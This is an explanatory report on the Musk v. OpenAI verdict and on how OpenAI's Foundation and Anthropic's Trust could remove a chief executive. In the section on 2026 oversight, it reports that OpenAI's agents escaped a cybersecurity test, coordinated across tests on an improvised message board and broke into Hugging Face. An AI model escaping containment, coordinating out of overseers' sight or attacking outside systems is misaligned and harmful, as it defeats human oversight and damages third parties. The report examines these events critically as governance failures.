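The order on the last document gave Musk's lawyers access to it but did not decide whether jurors could see it. Parties often have to hand over material that jurors never see. The January order did not decide whether jurors could see the first three documents either. A judge deciding whether to hold a trial can consider a document if its contents could be presented to the jury in some acceptable form, and neither side disputed that these documents existed.

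### Three weeks of testimony about who was honest

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Judge Gonzalez Rogers sat with a nine-person advisory jury, whose findings she could accept or reject. Judges traditionally decide claims about trusts and unjust enrichment, so the parties had no automatic right to a jury. She limited the trial to the dispute over the charity and ruled that AI's possible threat to humanity's survival was outside its scope.

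Musk testified for three days and at times lost his temper under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). Former insiders then testified unfavourably about Altman to the jury. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley described him as misleading people, and Zilis described the board's alarm at the release of ChatGPT. Altman took the stand on 12 May, denied that he had meant to deceive anyone, and attributed the complaints to misunderstandings.

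The judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), which quotes her, found no smoking gun in the first two weeks of evidence, although jurors had already heard the journal. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* reports that in closing arguments on 14 May, Musk's lawyers again attacked Altman's credibility, while OpenAI's urged jurors to ask, "Who's telling the truth?"

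Savitt told The American Lawyer (2026) that only Musk had testified that Altman and Brockman made him false promises in 2017 and 2018, and that every other witness who spoke to the allegation, including those Musk called, contradicted him. Savitt was describing a case he had won, and the written assurances exist regardless of what the witnesses remembered. But he identified a gap in Musk's case. Most witnesses who called Altman dishonest were describing how he treated directors and executives years later, so a juror could have believed them and still doubted that Altman had tricked Musk.

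### Why Musk lost

On 18 May, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off date for each claim, which depends on the day Musk sued that defendant.

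| Claim | Time allowed | Too late if the harm came before |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Microsoft's alleged help | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Most of the events Musk complained of were older than all three dates. He had stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and he had last paid towards OpenAI's rent in September 2020. But under California law, the time limit for suing may start only when a person discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. According to Daily Journal, Musk placed the decisive moment in 2023, when, he said, Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the caps on profits. The January order does not quite support that description, because the investment had its own cap, though a rising one.

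Musk's own statements made his case harder to win. He testified in his deposition that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and in 2020 he publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured" by Microsoft. Altman had sent him the terms of the planned for-profit in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Before the trial, Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI to argue that Zilis had also passed him information while she was a director. In Musk's favour, there was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the caps were, or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property into the business. The jurors gave no reasons, but what Musk had read, said and posted probably influenced the verdict more than Brockman's private writing, for which the case is remembered.

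Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to throw the case out over timing, because the parties disagreed about facts that a jury should weigh. After the verdict she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". These positions are consistent, because before the trial she had to assume that jurors might believe Musk.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a calendar technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict neither supports his claim nor clears Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because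 when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

Law360 reported on the day of the verdict that the judge would also rule in writing. Because the jury was advisory, the judge has to make the official findings, so an appeals court would examine the written ruling. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a written judgment or a filed appeal.

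The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether they required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit or publish its technology, or whether anyone had deceived him. It did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have counted against him. It also did not rule on whether a judge can remove a charity's chief executive at a donor's request, which would have come up only if Musk had won.

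### Whether people will stop writing things down

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman how it felt to have everyone reading his journal. "Well, it's very painful," he answered, adding that he wasn't ashamed of anything in it. He also said, without giving a reason, that he had stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

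The lawsuit doesn't explain why Brockman stopped keeping notes, because Musk did not sue until February 2024. Brockman may have seen a legal fight coming, especially after the board removed him in November 2023. He may also have been busy, or have lost the habit. His example is weak evidence that litigation stops executives from keeping notes, although anyone who watched him testify now has a reason to stop.

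Others had reason for caution before this trial. The Wall Street Journal notes that prosecutors of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, obtained his top lieutenant's journal and her running list of "Things Sam Is Freaking Out About". Such records are valuable because people write them candidly, and they lose that value once writers expect others to read them. Courts can penalize an executive for deleting a journal after a lawsuit becomes likely, but no rule requires executives to keep one in the first place.

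If notes become rarer, executives will probably cut back more than the employees who accuse them. An employee who thinks the chief executive is lying still has a reason to write down what happened, because she may need to prove it, but an executive with doubts about his own conduct has little to gain from recording them. Future courts could then have plenty of accusers' notes and few like Brockman's, in which a powerful person argues with himself. Having fewer notes would also hurt executives who acted honestly. Brockman had to defend his entries to a jury about eight and a half years after he wrote them. A later entry recording what he had decided to tell Musk, and why, might have settled the matter in his favour.

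Courts can limit the damage by keeping requests for personal files narrow and sealing whatever is irrelevant. Boards can do more by keeping good minutes, so that nobody has to depend on diaries. If OpenAI's directors had recorded in their 2017 minutes which structures they had considered, what they had told their largest donor and what remained undecided, both sides in 2026 would have had a better record than one founder's diary.

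## Repairing the structure: who could remove a chief executive today

Musk asked a judge to remove Altman but lost the case before she had to consider the request, so the decision still belongs to OpenAI's directors. The rules for choosing them changed in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation on certain conditions. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, a trust picks most of the directors. At both companies, people with a duty to the mission have the formal power to replace the chief executive, but they are not known to have tried to use it under the present rules.

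### What OpenAI promised

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the company. While it holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create most new classes of shares that carry the right to vote for directors.

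Shareholders other than the Foundation have a limited power to remove directors, although a law firm's summary in JD Supra, *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, describes the Foundation's power as exclusive. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the company's charter lets holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. In October 2025 the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft 27 percent, and other investors and staff 47 percent. If votes matched those stakes, Microsoft had more than a third of the votes outside the Foundation, so the other shareholders could not have removed a director this way without Microsoft's support. The Foundation could also have refilled the seats immediately with people it preferred.

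On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they follow the usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require safety changes or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

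OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by the coalition that had opposed the restructuring. The distinction could matter in a dismissal. If a chief executive misled the company's directors about a safety test, they could plausibly treat his removal as a safety decision and disregard the cost to investors. If he misled them about a personal investment, they would probably have to weigh that cost. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety were not behind the 2023 dismissal, so the mission-only rule might not have covered it. The Foundation's directors are in a clearer position because they owe their duty to the mission in every decision.

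### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, the loss of its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

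A state court in San Francisco decides disputes between the two sides about the agreement. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. But the notice period gives the attorney general only a chance to go to court, not a veto. The agreement lists no fines and does not let the attorney general appoint or dismiss anyone.

The attorneys general keep their ordinary powers over charities and, according to Fried and Reiter, could apparently intervene if the Foundation appointed company directors who acted against the mission, or failed to remove them. Such a case would reach the chief executive only indirectly, because the state would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation had breached its duty by keeping directors who had kept him. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess directors about personnel, so the attorneys general are better placed to stop OpenAI from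 dismantling the Foundation's powers than to make the Foundation use them.

### Two boards with nine directors in common

In October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The settlement bars the committee's chair from joining the company's board but lets him attend all its meetings and receive the information its directors regularly get. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the board.

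Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline to have at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board. The Delaware settlement gave OpenAI a year to meet this requirement, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's wording differs slightly, referring to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would exclude a newcomer.

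The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. On nonprofit control overall, it concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum but not the intent. Nine directors are supposed to put the mission first at the Foundation while also trying to raise the company's value. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit scholar, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

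OpenAI, quoted by Fried and Reiter, says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success moving together and avoids fragmented governance. This defence has some merit, because a director who sits on both boards hears about a product launch when the company does, whereas OpenAI's old directors complained of learning too late. But the nine directors who sit on both boards lack distance from the company. The settlement requires yearly training on these directors' two sets of duties, but one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer.

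Several of the nine also have business ties to OpenAI. The report card notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company in an OpenAI partner programme. It also lists Adam D'Angelo, along with Altman and Brockman, as holding equity in the chip maker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the settlement. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, according to Not For Private Gain. These ties give the directors more to lose from a crisis than an ordinary independent director would have, but they don't show that the directors would protect Altman. D'Angelo voted to dismiss him in 2023.

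### How the powers worked in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May. He said it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. This counts in favour of the arrangement, but delays that the company accepts willingly do not show what would happen if the chief executive objected. Outsiders also do not know which models he meant.

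A harder test came in July. OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the warnings OpenAI had received:

- In May a team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand its significance.
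- On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced it. These were the kind of decisions that the settlement had placed under the committee's oversight. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the company needs a rule that sends such incidents to the committee automatically. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it needs different members or more help. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

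More help seems necessary either way. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and in September the Foundation still had no chief executive of its own. Taylor testified in May that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation does not do safety research, but overseeing that research takes time and expertise, and the committee's members are part-time directors.

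Christiano brings some of the safety experience that Rosie Campbell complained the new directors lacked. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked people to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

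On 28 September news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The company can therefore hold back an important product, but the episode is weak evidence about the Foundation, because OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee asked for the decision. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates normally makes the final judgment that a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

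California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The lawsuit shows that the state is willing to confront OpenAI a year after approving its structure. It may also reveal what the committee knew, since discovery could produce its minutes and messages, as it produced Brockman's journal in Musk's lawsuit.

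### Anthropic's Trust and its rivals for control

Anthropic's founders, by contrast, were free to choose a structure. They created a public benefit corporation, then gave outsiders a say over its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. At first they could elect one of five directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised money. The Trust can now choose four of seven directors.

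Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, describes how control is divided among several classes of shares. The table shows who can vote on what.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of four directors |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
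| A | The public, founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The founders decide by majority how to use their Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

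In late October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. That could be a weakness in judging whether a model is dangerous, but it matters less in judging whether a chief executive has been honest, which is closer to what people who have run large institutions know.

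### Whether anyone can overrule the Trust

Opinions about how secure the Trust is have varied with the documents available. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, doubted that the Trust could resist the shareholders. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the charter from before the public offering and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers as long as the Trust kept its special shares. However, Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders dismiss the trustees, though its full terms were not public when they wrote in May 2026. A charter and a separate trust agreement can contain different rules, which may explain the disagreement.

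The public offering seems to have changed who holds the most power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employees would receive shares so that they could break ties on some corporate issues. The two accounts are consistent if employees decide when the founders and the Trust are deadlocked. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

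Outside investors can probably no longer end the Trust by themselves. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of general votes, so no majority is possible without it. Investors could end the Trust alone only if the rules for ending it excluded the founders' share from the count.

The first notable safety decision after the listing came from management. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Nothing public appears to show that the board or the Trust ordered the delay, voted on it or was consulted, though they may have discussed it privately. Because the chief executive himself favoured the delay, it does not show whether they could impose one on him.

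### Counting the votes

At both companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive. The table assumes that every director votes, that a simple majority decides, and that OpenAI's company board consists of the nine directors it shares with the Foundation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to dismiss the chief executive | 5 of 9 | 4 of 7 |
| Who chose the voters | The Foundation's board chose all nine | The Trust can choose four, and the founders control the election of three |
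| Who can replace the voters | 6 of the Foundation's 11 directors; other shareholders can remove up to three a year | 3 of 5 trustees can replace the four; the founders can replace the three |
| Who can replace those people | The Foundation's directors elect one another | The trustees choose their successors; founders and employees can overrule them |

Altman has a vote on OpenAI's company board. If he voted to keep his job, removing him would require the votes of five of the other eight directors. At least one of the five would have to be Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez or Vince, all of whom have business ties to OpenAI that critics have questioned.

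Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could also replace the company's board with people willing to dismiss Altman. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. If both agreed, they would need just four of the shared directors, one fewer than a vote on the company's board would require. The four without those particular ties (Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman) would be enough, but only if all of them agreed. Kolter and Christiano could therefore decide the outcome, although the report card treats two as a token number. Not For Private Gain also defines business ties more broadly and suggests that a majority of the directors have them.

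It also matters who chose the directors who would vote on removing a chief executive. Altman proposed Taylor and D'Angelo for OpenAI's board as part of the 2023 settlement, although D'Angelo was already a director. The board formally chose everyone who came later, but Altman has been a member since March 2024, so he has had a vote on most of his supervisors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, oversimplifies this by writing that Altman himself selected the current board.

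On numbers alone, a removal looks easier at Anthropic. The Trust's four directors are a majority and could outvote Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. If the four refused to act, three trustees could replace them, assuming that the trustees also decide by simple majority. With one seat empty, though, the trustees could split two against two. The founders helped to select the first trustees. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

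### What staff and investors could still do

Board votes alone did not decide the outcome in 2023, because employees could leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them. OpenAI's settlement does not change that. If six Foundation directors replaced the company's board tomorrow and the new board dismissed Altman, the decision would hold legally, because investors could remove at most three of the nine directors in a year and the Foundation would refill those seats. But the engineers' willingness to keep working would still depend on a good explanation and a successor they respected.

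The directors would have some advantages their predecessors lacked. OpenAI now employs thousands of people, too many for a rival to hire in a weekend. The charter protects directors from liability for putting the mission first on safety matters, so a company lawyer could not easily tell them they had a duty to save the business whatever the consequences. They could also cite a written promise to two states.

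The Foundation has much more to lose, however. The board risked other people's fortunes in 2023, but today's directors would also be risking the charity's own stake, which is worth close to $200 billion. If a dismissal reduced OpenAI's value by a third, the Foundation would be about $67 billion poorer on paper. That is more than sixty times the $1 billion it said in March that it planned to spend over the next year. A director could sincerely argue that the money would do more good than a new chief executive.

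At Anthropic, the public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so their main way to put pressure on the company is to sell their shares. Selling would hurt the company, but its staff would not depend on a single private sale, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, because they can eventually sell their shares on the public market whether or not the chief executive stays. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote, but they supply much of the computing power that Anthropic needs, and this could give them some of the influence that Microsoft had over OpenAI.

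The employees' position is more unusual. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, they could rescue a popular chief executive by joining the founders in overruling the Trust, without having to threaten to resign. Amodei would first need a majority of the seven founders. Counting himself and his sister, if she supported him, he would need two more. This might be an orderly way to correct a bad mistake by the trustees. It would also let a chief executive survive a justified removal if his colleagues liked him and had not seen the evidence, as most of OpenAI's employees had not.

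### Directors who answer to nobody

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, objects to giving mission directors power over investors. He and Idan Reiter call them "agents without principals", because humanity, unlike shareholders, cannot replace directors who serve it badly. Most critics expect mission directors to do too little, because they need investors' money and employees' goodwill. Fried and Reiter argue that such directors may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

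Their main precedent is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could protect the brand's social mission even against Unilever's wishes. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's right to sell the ice cream, over Unilever's objections. Several American states sold their holdings in Unilever, and a long legal fight followed. In 2022 Unilever let the licensee go on selling permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they had wanted to prevent.

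Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. The boycott cannot explain all of the loss, since Unilever also alarmed investors in January 2022 by bidding for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. Fried and Reiter also disclose that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper. The failure of the directors' own plan is harder to dismiss than the figure for Unilever's losses.

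Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman ended with him still in charge and many safety-minded people gone. The comparison is weaker here because the directors' stated complaint was about Altman's candour. Better preparation might also have changed the result, in which case the episode is more a lesson about how to remove a chief executive than about who should have the power to do so. Fried also told Gioino in June that all the directors who cared about safety had left, but that was before Christiano joined.

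Fried thinks Anthropic's version is more workable because trustees who fear dismissal will back down before they do serious damage. He said this before the prospectus appeared. If the power to overrule the Trust has moved from outside investors to founders and employees, it protects investors less than he supposed and the chief executive more. He and Reiter also acknowledge that, with any such switch, trustees who worry about losing their power may do too little with it.

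Other companies offer limited guidance. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, but its job is to earn money for a school, so its interests are much the same as other shareholders'. Patagonia and Mozilla have mission-minded owners but no outside investors. That leaves Fried and Reiter with three cases of real conflict between mission and investors, one of which has not yet had a crisis. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society overall.

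Defenders of these structures can answer that directors whom investors can dismiss will rarely sacrifice profit for safety, and that governments have been slow to step in. Fried and Reiter accept that government has limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology. The events of 2026 also fit the older worry better than Fried and Reiter's. Critics of the OpenAI Foundation ask why it did not stop a test that had shown warning signs for weeks, and nobody accuses it of stopping too many models.

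### Making the mission enforceable

Lévesque (2026) wrote *Public Good or Private Gain?* for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that their different structures make little difference because all three need enormous sums of money and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay are small counterexamples, though neither lasted long enough to cost much compared with the companies' revenue. Lévesque then turns from the structures to ways to enforce the companies' missions.

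Enforcement is hardest at Anthropic. It is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises its purpose the way California's supervises the Foundation's. Shareholders can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, and Delaware law makes this easier at a listed company, where a holding worth $2 million is enough. But shareholders will seldom win, because directors only have to be informed, be free of conflicts, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment might approve. Members of the public harmed by Anthropic's technology cannot sue on these grounds.

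Outsiders have more ways to hold OpenAI to account, if they can find out what is happening there. Not For Private Gain wants the company's annual reports to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the committee has used its powers, how it hears about incidents, and whether the Foundation has its own lawyers. Those lawyers would be particularly useful to directors considering dismissing a chief executive. The coalition also points out that OpenAI published a narrower safety framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. State penalties apply to the new framework, but some of OpenAI's stronger promises, such as stopping development when a model reaches critical capabilities, appear only in its older, voluntary one. Moving those promises into the new framework would let the state enforce them without first proving that any director had neglected the mission.

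OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Fried told Gioino that if investors dislike the structure, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. California's attorney general could refuse, since the agreement cannot change without the state's consent, but a very large public offering and the Foundation's fortune would depend on the answer.
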